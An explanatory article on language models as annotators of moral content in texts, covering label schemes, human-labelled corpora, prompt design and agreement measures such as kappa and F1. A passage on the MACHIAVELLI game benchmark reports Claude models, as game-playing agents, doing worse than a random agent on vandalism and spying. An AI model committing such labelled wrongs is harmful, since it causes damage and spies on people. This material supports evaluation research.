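# Language models as annotators of moral content in text scenarios, and their accuracy compared with people

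## What a moral label records

Moral annotation means reading a text and recording, in a fixed form, what in it bears on right and wrong. The texts can be stories, scenes from games, news reports or social-media posts. Each recorded answer is a moral label, and the people who give these answers are annotators. For years, annotators were trained students or paid online workers. Researchers now often use large language models instead, because having people label tens of thousands of texts is slow and expensive.

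Much of the demand for moral labels comes from social science. *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)* (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the moral content of messages may help researchers understand subjects such as online radicalisation and vaccine hesitancy. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) mentions one study that used labelled tweets from the Baltimore protests to predict violent protest, and another that used tweets about Hurricane Sandy to study charitable donation. Labelling by hand is expensive. The *LML* project (2024) set out to add one new label to an existing collection of some 35,000 tweets, but its funding covered only two of the collection's seven parts.

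### Five questions about one scenario

A scenario is a short narrative text in which someone acts or must decide. Here is an invented one:

> A nurse promises a patient she will call his daughter in the evening. She forgets. When he asks about it in the morning, she tells him she made the call.

An annotator could face at least five different questions about it.

| Question | A sound answer | A typical mistake |
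|---|---|---|
| Does the scenario contain anything of moral significance? | Yes | Missing it, because the wording is flat |
| What kind? | A broken promise and a lie | Reporting only one of them, or adding an injury that the text does not mention |
| How serious is it? | Fairly minor, say 2 on a scale of 5 | Scoring everything a point too high |
| Was it wrong of her to say that she had called? | Yes | Excusing the lie because the forgetting was innocent |
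| On what ground? | Dishonesty | Naming the broken promise |

A moral label can record the verdict (whether an act was wrong), the ground (what makes it wrong), or the kinds of moral content in the scenario. Suppose a nurse on a busy ward forgets a call she promised to make and later lies about it. A list of kinds should include both the promise and the lie, because both are morally relevant. The ground includes only what makes the act in question wrong. Many people would forgive the nurse for forgetting the call, and fewer would forgive her for lying about it. The verdict also depends on which act the question names. "Was she wrong?" leaves the annotator to choose between the forgetting and the lie, and two careful people may choose differently.

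A labeller can be right about some parts of a label and wrong about others. Someone who answers "yes, physical harm, very serious, wrong, because the patient suffered" gets the presence of moral content and the verdict right, but the type, seriousness and reason wrong. These errors also have different effects. A labeller who scores every scenario a point too high on seriousness still ranks them correctly, which may be all a study needs. One who reaches correct verdicts for mistaken reasons will score perfectly on any test that checks only verdicts.

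A model's performance can differ widely between questions about the same texts. Hoover and colleagues trained a neural network, of a type older than today's language models, to reproduce annotators' labels on tweets. They scored it with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the network's detections are correct with how many of the true cases it finds. The network scored 0.80 at detecting whether a tweet expressed any moral sentiment. It scored lower at detecting specific kinds, with 0.70 for fairness, 0.63 for care, 0.47 for authority, 0.43 for loyalty and 0.41 for purity. Hoover and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arose because the network had few examples of the less common kinds to learn from.

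People also label some aspects of moral content more consistently than others. In the same group's experience, annotators agreed well enough about whether a given kind of moral sentiment was present, but much less about which kind was dominant, so the group advises researchers to ask only about presence. *Development and validation of the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary* summarises psychological research in which people decide quickly whether an act is right or wrong but need much longer to explain why. Models can likewise reach the same verdicts as people but give different reasons.

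### Content, language and approval

When someone calls a text "moral", they can easily confuse three things. The first is moral content in the events, such as somebody lying, stealing, rescuing someone or keeping a promise. The second is moral language, where the speaker praises, condemns or appeals to a value. The third is the labeller's own approval or disapproval of the events or the speaker. Two invented texts illustrate the differences.

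> Police said that a man took a bicycle from outside the library on Tuesday and sold it the same afternoon.

> The café has stopped doing oat milk. Absolute DISGRACE. They have betrayed every regular who ever trusted them.

The police report has moral content because it describes a bicycle theft, but it contains no moral language. The café post uses strong moral words, "disgrace" and "betrayed", but describes only a change to a menu. A labeller should mark only the report when looking for wrongdoing, and only the post when looking for moral language. The labeller's own opinion of the theft or the menu change should not affect either label.

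Most of the large human-labelled collections record something close to moral language. Hoover's annotators followed a coding guide that instructed them to rely mainly on explicit signals in the text and to guess at the author's intentions only where the guess was strongly defensible. But they could not simply count moral words. In one example from the guide, someone writes that they are going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is too cute. The writer plainly means no harm, so according to the guide the post probably does not belong with a sincere statement that somebody deserves to be murdered.

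One part of the Twitter collection consists of tweets containing words from a lexicon built for research on hate speech and offensive language. By majority vote, the annotators marked 4,452 of these 4,961 tweets as non-moral. Many readers would think some of those tweets were wrong to post, but the annotators were asked whether a tweet expressed a moral concern, and an insult usually does not.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, made a similar distinction in German texts that included parliamentary debates, newspaper commentaries and court reports. They retrieved passages containing at least one word from a list of about 3,000 morality-indicating terms, then had annotators decide whether each passage invoked a moral value in support of a demand. For example, a passage attacking a mayor for staying silent on child poverty while promoting prestige projects counted,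 but one saying that researchers had collected data on child poverty did not. Only 18% of passages counted in the training and development sets, and 45% in the test set, where experts rechecked passages first marked as neutral. Moralising in this sense is narrower than moral language in general, since it requires a demand, but the figures are still a good reason not to label a passage as moral just because it contains a moral word.

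Approval is the hardest of the three to keep out. Becker and colleagues state that they do not aim to rate moralising as good or bad, but an annotator has to notice a moral concern before marking it, and people may best notice the concerns they share. Ten of the thirteen people who labelled the Twitter collection placed themselves on the liberal side of politics. They averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5. Hoover's group thinks such leanings probably affect labels on political tweets, but had not yet tested this. The coding guide also describes a post that calls current events around abortion "reprehensible", which can't be labelled from the text alone because the label depends on the writer's background. A secular liberal would probably be complaining about rights, while a conservative Christian might be concerned about the sanctity of life or the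 body.

The nurse scenario contains no praise, blame or appeal to a value, so an annotator who applied the Twitter guide strictly could mark it non-moral. A high score on tweets is therefore weak evidence that a model will find the moral content in a story told without moral language.

### The main label schemes

The most widely used list of moral concerns comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts them into five groups, called foundations. Care covers kindness and the avoidance of harm. Fairness covers justice, rights and cheating. Loyalty covers duties to one's own group, and authority covers respect for hierarchy and tradition. Sanctity, which many researchers call purity, covers contamination and the desecration of what people hold sacred. Annotation schemes often split each foundation into a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, because a writer can condemn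 cruelty without praising kindness.

The theory does not directly address verdicts or seriousness, and its categories are broad. In Hoover's guide, "honesty" and "dishonest" are both marker words for fairness, so the nurse's lie goes under cheating. Her broken promise has no obvious category. It could go under cheating, or perhaps under subversion, the vice paired with authority, where the guide lists betraying one's role. Researchers therefore cannot use these labels to distinguish lying from promise-breaking.

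Psychologists also dispute the theory itself. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations of the theory's two questionnaires, describes its central claim that the foundations are innate systems, available to all humans, on which each culture builds its own morality. Critics question whether the foundations are innate and whether there are five, and some trace all moral judgement back to perceived harm. Researchers who use the theory also differ on which foundations to include. *LML* adds liberty, which the Twitter collection lacks, and Becker's group also includes it, for a total of six.

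The labels can still be useful, since a category can work as an instruction for reading a text even if no separate mental system lies behind it. But if the systems aren't separate, the boundary between the categories may be at fault when a labeller confuses loyalty with authority.

The ETHICS dataset takes another approach and asks mainly for verdicts. It is a benchmark of short English items, in five parts named after common-sense morality and four ideas from moral philosophy. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, lay out what an annotator decides in each part, and the nurse can be recast to fit all of them:

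- Commonsense morality asks whether an action is morally wrong. The nurse told the patient that she had called when she had not: wrong.
- Deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties, asks whether an excuse is reasonable. "I couldn't call your daughter, because the phone lines were down" is reasonable; "because I don't like Tuesdays" is not.
- Justice asks whether an expectation or treatment is reasonable. The patient expects the call because she promised it, which is reasonable.
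- Utilitarianism asks which of two options is better for overall welfare. A night in which the daughter gets the call beats one in which she does not.
- Virtue asks whether a person shows a given trait. For "dishonest", the answer is yes.

The dataset doesn't record the reason for a label or how serious a wrong is. Its label "not morally wrong" covers both a hard choice that someone made well and an act with no moral side. Machidon and colleagues also object that a labeller can settle many of the original items from factual plausibility or surface wording, without weighing anything moral. They therefore selected 500 items, 100 from each part, that seemed to depend on moral considerations.

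They added ten principles to those items as possible grounds: harm, veracity (telling the truth), promissory fidelity (keeping promises), justice, reparation (making up for wrongs one has done), beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. The list is adapted from work by the philosopher Robert Audi, who built on W. D. Ross's theory of *prima facie* duties. A *prima facie* duty is one that binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a given case. Several can apply at once, so annotators may tick more than one principle.

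This list suits the nurse's case much better than the five foundations do, since the lie and the broken promise each have their own category. But it omits group loyalty, obedience to authority and purity, so an annotator who objects to the desecration of a grave has to label the problem as disrespect or harm. In the commonsense part, annotators choose principles only after judging an act wrong, so the data doesn't include reasons for judging an act good or permissible. The list also doesn't measure how much each principle weighs in the case, which for Ross determines what one ought to do.

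### Three collections labelled by people

Most comparisons between models and annotators rely on a few existing corpora that people labelled with moral foundations. Skorski and Landowska (2025) use three of them in *Beyond Human Judgment*. Their counts differ from those in earlier descriptions of the corpora, sometimes by a lot.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Earlier description | As Skorski and Landowska use it |
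|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Tweets on seven topics | 35,108 tweets, 13 trained annotators | 33,686 tweets, 23 annotators |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Comments from 12 discussion forums | 16,123 comments, at least three trained annotators for each | 17,885 comments, 6 annotators |
| Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | Passages from online news | 1,010 articles, 63,958 highlighted passages, 557 online workers | 54,867 passages, 654 annotators |

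Some of the differences probably come from data cleaning and changes between releases. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), for instance, reports 34,987 unique tweets in the public version of the Twitter corpus. The gap between 13 and 23 Twitter annotators is harder to explain, and the totals are best treated as approximate.

The Twitter annotators were undergraduate research assistants who went through repeated training sessions. At least three of them read each tweet and chose from eleven labels: the five virtues, the five vices and "non-moral". The tweets covered Hurricane Sandy and politically charged topics such as Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and the 2016 US presidential election. Even on these topics, moral sentiment was too rare for random sampling, so Hoover's group used a word-similarity score to pick out tweets likely to contain it. The corpus therefore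 has a higher base rate of moral language (the share of texts that truly contain it) than a random sample of tweets on the same topics would.

The Reddit corpus covers US politics, French politics and everyday moral life, according to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024). Its annotators used eight categories, with proportionality as a separate category. The everyday forums most resemble scenarios because people there respond to others' accounts of their own actions. For example, one comment that Skorski and Landowska reprint scolds somebody for waiting a week to report a stolen cat. However, the annotators labelled the reaction, and the story that prompted it may be missing.

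The news passages come from a different procedure. Hopp and colleagues recruited 854 members of the US public through an online platform, of whom 557 finished. Each read fifteen randomly chosen articles, plus five that everyone read. For each article, annotators received one moral foundation at random and highlighted whatever seemed to reflect it. Hopp and colleagues wanted quick, intuitive reactions from many people, and argued that long training does not make moral labels more reliable. Their original aim was to build a dictionary that scored words by how often annotators highlighted them. If annotators looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, it would get a care score of 0.8.

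That design works better for building a dictionary than for testing a labeller. An annotator assigned to loyalty won't mark a cruel act, because nobody asked about cruelty, so an unmarked passage may still have moral content. Skorski and Landowska therefore call the combined label "any moral content" unreliable for the news passages, where the data contain only positive marks. The labels for single foundations don't have this problem, but annotators often disagree about them, more so in the news passages than in the tweets or the Reddit comments.

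## How a language model is made to label a scenario

A researcher gives a language model only a prompt, a written instruction sent with the text, whereas human annotators learn the label scheme from a coding guide and training sessions. The researcher decides how much the prompt explains, what form the answer must take, and how to handle answers in any other form. These decisions can affect the labels more than the choice of model does.

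### From a definition to a recorded label

Skorski and Landowska used a prompt short enough to go through line by line. It first gives the model a role, that of an expert in moral psychology who classifies text according to the theory of Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind Moral Foundations Theory. For each foundation, the model must then write "true" if the text expresses moral values from it and "false" if not. The answer has to be in JSON, a format of named fields that a program can read. For the nurse who lied about a forgotten call, one defensible answer would be:

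```
{
  "care/harm": false,
  "fairness/cheating": true,
  "loyalty/betrayal": false,
  "authority/subversion": false,
  "sanctity/degradation": false
}
```

The usual first step is to define each label. Skorski and Landowska's prompt names the foundations without defining them, so the labels depend on what the model learned about Haidt's theory during training. That is reasonable for a theory people have written so much about, but it would not work for a new scheme. Becker and colleagues, who used their own narrow definition of moralising, built their prompts from their annotation manual. They then revised the prompts after checking the output, for example by tightening the rules for implicit demands and describing neutral passages that merely mention a value.

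The wording of the question can affect the labels. Skorski and Landowska ask what the text "expresses", so a strict reader could answer "false" five times for the nurse scenario, which has no moral language. In *MoVa*, a collection of labelled datasets and prompts, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) ask whether the text "involves" each foundation, which suits a story better. But their prompt also describes the text as "morality-related", which might encourage a model to find moral content where there is none. Researchers who want labels for events should say so in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to mark what people do even if nobody comments on it.

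Skorski and Landowska sent each text to the model in a separate query. Sending fifty at once would be cheaper, but the model could then judge each text by comparison with the others.

**Temperature.** A model writes its answer in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.4, it writes "true" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 79% at 0.30 (the value Skorski and Landowska chose), about 98% at 0.10, and always at 0.

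A low temperature makes labels easier to reproduce but not more accurate. At a temperature of 0, a model that slightly favours "true" gives the same output as one that is nearly certain. Chen and colleagues used 0, and *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) used 0.10. Skorski and Landowska used 0.30, where outputs vary more, and repeated their runs to check that the results were stable.

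A program converts the five fields of the model's answer into ones and zeros. It may also have to convert labels from one scheme to another. For example, Bulla's group merged the Reddit corpus's equality and proportionality labels into fairness before making any comparisons.

Some answers are invalid because a field is missing or the model has written an essay instead of giving a label. Llama 2, a small model from 2023, often gave Bulla's group long and inconsistent replies. A researcher can send the query again, record the label as missing, or fill in a default. Filling in "false" is risky because it records a technical failure as a judgement that the text has no moral content.

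Refusals are harder to deal with. In a side experiment by Skorski and Landowska, the content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10% of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual. For one comment, an Anthropic model's output included a question about whether the phrase "Algerian dictator" was factually correct. Such problems affected less than 1% of the texts for the models in the main results. A 10% loss would matter a great deal, though, because filters remove the most hostile posts rather than a random sample, and a study of hostility needs those posts.

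Researchers can run the same prompt several times, or give it to several models, and take the majority answer. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Becker's group took a majority vote of five models under each of seven prompt designs, and the vote always scored lower than the best single model, Cohere's Command A.

### One prompt or several

Bulla's group tested whether a model does better when the task is split into two prompts. They used Reddit comments, about half on everyday moral life and half on US politics. In the single-prompt version, the model decided both whether a comment had moral content and which foundations it touched. In the double-prompt version, the model first decided whether a comment had moral content and then, only if it answered yes, received a second prompt about the foundations.

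The table gives results for the first question, whether a comment has any moral content. Accuracy is the share of comments for which the model's label matched the one chosen by the majority of annotators.

| Model | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, two prompts | F1, one prompt | F1, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
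| Mixtral (8x7B) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 gained most on political comments, where its accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.81. According to Bulla and colleagues, the single prompt led it to label too much as moral. A model may be more likely to answer "no" to a yes-or-no question than to pick none of five listed foundations. GPT-4 also improved slightly at naming the foundations, with F1 rising from 0.50 to 0.55, while GPT-3.5 fell from 0.50 to 0.48. A drawback of the two-step design is that a model that wrongly answers "no" at the first step never reaches the second.

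All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is more useful for seeing what can go wrong than for choosing a design for a current model.

Chen's group compared five separate prompts, one for each foundation, with a single prompt covering all five. With GPT-4o-mini on Reddit comments, the single prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Because the two versions also differed in wording, the group went back to one prompt per foundation and added to each prompt which of the other four foundations the model had already found. This produced about the same gain, which suggests that including the other labels helps the model decide on the next one.

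These results don't conflict with Bulla's, because the second prompt in the double-prompt design also covered all the foundations together. A sensible starting point is to use one prompt to ask whether a scenario has any moral content and a second to ask about all the foundations at once.

### Definitions, examples and explanations

The German study by Becker's group is the broadest of these prompt tests, and it used newer models. The models had to decide whether a passage moralises. The table below shows five of the seven designs, scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for passages that moralise and passages that do not.

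| Model | Minimal instruction | Detailed, step by step | Detailed plus ten examples | Detailed plus written explanation | Based on full manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Command A | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
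| Majority vote | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Every model scored higher when the prompt explained the task in detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score almost doubled, a much larger difference than the gap between the best and worst models on the same detailed prompt. But more detail did not always help, since Haiku's score dropped to 0.55 with the prompt based on the annotation manual.

Chen's group, by contrast, found no significant gain from adding definitions of the moral foundations. But definitions seemed to help with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that treats moral rules as solutions to problems of living together. On paragraphs from ethnographic studies, the prompt with definitions scored best on four of the theory's seven categories, and the plain prompt scored best on two. Chen's group suggests that models may have seen less text about this theory, or that its categories are harder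 to grasp.

The two studies suggest that definitions matter most when a scheme is unfamiliar or uses a familiar word in an unusual sense. This will often be true of labels for scenarios. The word "deception" alone, for example, doesn't specify whether a particular study counts a bluff at cards, a surprise party or a nurse who says nothing about a forgotten call.

Researchers can also put labelled examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting). Bulla's group tried six and twelve randomly chosen examples with two smaller models. With twelve, overall F1 for the five foundations rose from 0.34 to 0.41 for Mistral and from 0.43 to 0.48 for Mixtral. Mixtral's score rose from 0.55 to 0.64 on care but fell slightly on loyalty. The size of Mistral's gain is uncertain because another table in the paper lists its score without examples as 0.24. Mistral scored 0.43 with two prompts and no examples, so splitting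 the task helped it at least as much as twelve examples did.

Examples seem to help newer models less. Chen's group found no significant gain over their plain prompt, and in the German study ten examples helped Llama 4 Scout but hurt Mistral Small. Becker and colleagues report that examples tended to reduce missed cases while detailed instructions tended to reduce false alarms, so the choice could depend on which error a study can better tolerate.

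Examples also pass on the habits of whoever labelled them. One example in Chen's prompt, a news sentence about a lawsuit over broken promises to revive a neighbourhood, is labelled as fairness, loyalty and authority. A model that followed this example closely might give the nurse's broken promise the same three labels. The choice of example would then determine, more or less by accident, how the model labels a case that the theory leaves open.

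Asking a model to explain its labels has done little to improve accuracy. Skorski and Landowska tried asking for step-by-step reasoning and noticed no significant difference. However, their answer format put the reasoning after all five labels, so if a model followed the format, its reasoning could hardly have changed them. Chen's group put the reason before each label, which is a fairer test, and their prompt still did no better. In the German study, explanations helped some models and hurt others, though they made the models agree more with each other. Explanations can still be worth requesting because they give a person something to check.

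### Graded labels

True-or-false answers don't record how serious a wrong is. The simplest remedy is to ask for a number, but a model that sees several scenarios together may just rank them. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional? (2026)* includes a prompt meant to prevent this. It defines each level of the scale and instructs the model to give a minor breach of a social norm −1 even if nothing else in the batch is worse. The model has to consider the severity of the harm or benefit, the actor's intent, how universal the violation or virtue is, and how many people are affected and how vulnerable they are. The study also compared the model's moral foundation labels with those of three annotators, and they matched the majority on 198 of 229 scenarios. That figure measures agreement on the kind of moral content, so it can't be used to judge the severity scores.

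Chen's group obtained graded scores in another way. Their model answers 1 or 0 for each foundation, and many services report the probabilities behind each token. The score is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0:

score = *p*(1) / (*p*(0) + *p*(1))

If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.72 and 0 a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.80. The score measures how sure the model is that something is present, not how serious it is, so a trivial fib could score close to 1 if the model is almost certain that it is a lie.

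Scores like these let researchers choose a cut-off. Most categories appeared in fewer than 5% of the ethnographic paragraphs, so Chen's group counted only the top 5% of scores as positive. This keeps a model from over-labelling rare categories, but it also fixes the number of positives in advance, which makes it a poor way to estimate how common a category is.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

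Before language models could follow instructions, researchers mostly counted words from moral dictionaries or trained a classifier on labelled texts. Word lists miss context and overlook wrongs described in neutral words. Classifiers do better on text like their training data. Mformer, a set of five classifiers trained on the Twitter, Reddit and news collections, beat Chen's prompt on those three sources. But a classifier also learns topics and phrases that accompany a label in its training data and may mean little elsewhere. On 132 short moral vignettes written by psychologists, the closest thing to scenarios in these tests, the prompt outperformed Mformer on all five foundations. A classifier also can't assign a category it wasn't trained on, whereas Chen's group could add liberty to their prompt and got only one vignette wrong on it. When Chen's group trained GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 examples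 from the older collections, the untrained version with a good prompt still did best in 12 of 20 comparisons on new kinds of text. Research on training continues, and *Less Is Moral (2026)* tests a language model trained to write structured moral labels, using Chen's prompt as the main untrained comparison.

### Labels that score an agent in a game

Moral labels can also be used to test AI systems. People or a model first label the scenes of a game. An AI agent then plays the game, and researchers score it by counting the labelled wrongs it commits.

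*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), an early test of this kind, used labels that people wrote in the source code of 25 text adventures from the 1980s. The work was too technical for online workers, so graduate and undergraduate students learned the games' programming language. They spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of code and marking every line that corresponded to a morally significant event. Because they could see in the code what the game would do next, they didn't have to guess at the consequences of an action.

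Each label has three parts: whether the event is good or bad, whether it concerns the agent itself or others, and a degree from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The students labelled an act as immoral if it had a bad aspect, even if something else might outweigh it. An agent's immorality score is the sum of the degrees of its bad acts towards others, so an agent that steals twice and commits one murder scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Agents that get further in a game have more chances to do wrong, so the group also divides this sum by the percentage of the game completed. If this agent completed 10%, the result would be 0.7.

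MACHIAVELLI applies the same idea to choose-your-own-adventure games, but a language model wrote the labels. The agent reads each scene and picks from a numbered list of choices, aiming to unlock achievements by reaching particular points in the story. The labels record violations such as killing, stealing and spying. In the developers' check, they correlated well with labels written by people.

The benchmark uses these labels to score each agent relative to one that chooses at random, whose result is set at 100 on every measure. If the random agent commits 20 labelled thefts in a game and another agent commits 15, the second agent scores 75 for stealing. Lower scores are better for stealing, while higher scores are better for achievements. A wrong label affects the score of every agent that reaches the scene and can distort comparisons between agents that take different routes.

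In June 2026 a developer rebuilt MACHIAVELLI for Inspect, an open-source AI evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, and ran it on the Claude models current at the time. The models surprisingly often did little better than the random agent. Opus did clearly worse than the random agent on vandalism, as did Sonnet on spying.

These results don't support strong conclusions. Each model played each of the 30 games only once, and Opus played only 24 because the developer ran out of credits. The Claude models also answered through Inspect's multiple-choice system, which differs slightly from the original method. The runs don't include Claude Fable 5, which was released a day later.

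The original design also complicates the scores because the agent sees only the current scene. An agent playing the nurse might have to choose what to tell the patient without knowing that she had forgotten to call. It could then make a statement that is labeled a lie without any way of knowing that the statement was false.

The other feature is that the original program picks a choice at random when an agent doesn't give a valid choice number. The score of an agent that often gets the format wrong will therefore drift towards 100, whatever its moral tendencies. This could be a problem with some models. In the 2026 runs, Claude Haiku almost always began its answers with a statement that it needed to think, although it was instructed to give only a number.

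## How agreement between a model and people is measured

Suppose a researcher wants to know in which of 1,000 game scenes one character deceives another. Human annotators mark 50 scenes as deceptive. A model given the same scenes marks 80, including 35 of those 50.

| | People: deceptive | People: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: deceptive | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Model: not deceptive | 15 | 905 | 920 |
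| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model and the annotators agree on 94% of the scenes, but the annotators marked fewer than half of the scenes that the model marked. A paper that reports only one of these facts can easily mislead its readers.

### Measures for two labellers

In the formulas below, *a* is the number of scenes that both the model and the annotators mark (35), *b* the number that only the model marks (45), *c* the number that only the annotators mark (15), *d* the number that neither marks (905), and *N* the total. The last column gives the result for a labeller that answers "not deceptive" for every scene.

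| Measure | Question it answers | Formula | Model | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | How often do the two labels match? | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 94% | 95% |
| Precision | When the model marks a scene, how often did people mark it too? | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 44% | undefined |
| Recall | What share of the scenes that people marked does the model find? | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 70% | 0% |
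| F1 | How good are precision and recall taken together? | 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | How accurate is the model if both kinds of scene count equally? | ½ [*a* / (*a* + *c*) + *d* / (*b* + *d*)] | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed what chance would produce? | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.51 | 0 |
| PABAK | Where does agreement lie on a scale on which 50% counts as zero? | 2*p*ₒ − 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

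Precision, recall and balanced accuracy treat the people's labels as correct. Swapping the model's labels with the people's would not change the other measures. The false negative rate is 1 minus recall, or 30% here. The false positive rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), or 45 out of 950, which is 4.7%.

F1 leaves out *d*, so the 905 scenes that nobody marked cannot raise it, which is useful when a feature is rare. But an F1 score is hard to interpret without the base rate. A labeller that marks every scene as deceptive would score 0.10 here and 0.67 on a collection in which half the scenes were deceptive.

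Cohen's kappa is calculated from the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, and the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ. The annotators mark 5% of the scenes as deceptive and the model marks 8%. If both labeled scenes at random at those rates, they would agree on "deceptive" in 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of scenes and on "not deceptive" in 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4%, so *p*ₑ is 87.8%. The observed agreement is 94%, which gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) = 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

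Some researchers prefer prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) because ordinary kappa can be low for a rare category even when two labellers rarely disagree. PABAK replaces the estimate of chance agreement with a fixed value, which is 50% when there are two possible answers. For yes-or-no labels, it therefore adds no information to percentage agreement and has the same weakness. In the table, the labeller that never reads a scene gets a higher PABAK than the model.

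Skorski and Landowska report human agreement as PABAK. Their highest value on the Reddit comments is 0.83, for sanctity, yet they estimate that the average annotator missed 55% of the comments that expressed it. Agreement can be high despite these misses because sanctity is rare, so annotators mostly agree by not marking it.

### What a low base rate does to each measure

Moral features are often rare, and when they are, whether a model looks good depends on the measure used. The table below holds the deception model's recall at 70% and its false positive rate at 4.7%, and changes only how common deception is.

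| Measure | 1% deceptive | 5% deceptive | 50% deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 94% | 83% |
| Precision | 13% | 44% | 94% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

As deception becomes rarer, percentage agreement and PABAK rise while precision, F1 and kappa fall. Precision falls most, because the model wrongly marks a small share of the scenes without deception, and there are many of those scenes. At a base rate of 1%, about seven of every eight scenes it marks as deceptive are false alarms.

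Balanced accuracy does not change with the base rate, so it is suitable for comparing results across collections with different base rates. However, it does not show what share of the marked scenes are false alarms. A researcher deciding whether to trust a list of marked scenes needs the precision, measured at the base rate of the collection where the model will be used.

The base rate can differ even between parts of one dataset. In Becker and colleagues' German corpus, it is 18% in the training set and 45% in the test set. A labeller with the deception model's error rates would have a precision of 76% on the training set and 92% on the test set.

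For a rare feature, the table of four counts is probably the most informative result to report, because readers can calculate every measure above from it. If there is no room for the table, precision, recall and the base rate together give nearly the same information.

### Several annotators, graded answers and multiple choices

Cohen's kappa covers two labellers. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a group, and it allows different people to label different texts as long as every text has the same number of labels:

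κ = (*P̄* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P̄* is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all texts. If two annotators call a scene deceptive and one does not, only one of the three pairs agrees, so that scene contributes 1/3. To calculate *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, the researcher pools everyone's labels, finds the share that each answer received, and adds up the squares of those shares. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rates instead.

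Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same text and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole collection. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher chooses how much each disagreement counts. On a five-point scale of seriousness, a common choice is the squared difference, so 2 against 3 counts as 1, and 2 against 5 counts as 9. Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa, in their basic forms, count both disagreements equally.

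With two labellers and a yes-or-no question, the three coefficients are usually close. In the deception example, all three round to 0.51. They can differ more when one labeller answers yes much more often than the other.

Some label schemes let the annotator choose several answers. Suppose an annotator gives veracity and promissory fidelity as the grounds for condemning the nurse who lied about a forgotten call, and a model gives veracity and respectfulness. An exact-match rule would score this as a complete failure. Jaccard overlap gives partial credit by dividing the number of choices the two have in common by the number that either of them made:

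*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Here they share one choice out of three, so *J* is 1/3. Researchers usually average *J* over all texts, and they need a rule for texts where neither side chose anything, since the formula then gives 0/0.

Jaccard overlap measures how similar two sets of choices are, but it does not correct for chance. Two labellers who tick "harm" for nearly every wrong act will overlap a good deal even if they pay little attention to the scenarios. One remedy is to use 1 − *J* as the measure of disagreement in Krippendorff's alpha.

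### Why a majority label flatters the model

When several people have labelled each text, researchers often score a model against the majority label. For a human baseline, they usually use the figure already available, how often two annotators agree with each other, but this is not comparable with the model's score.

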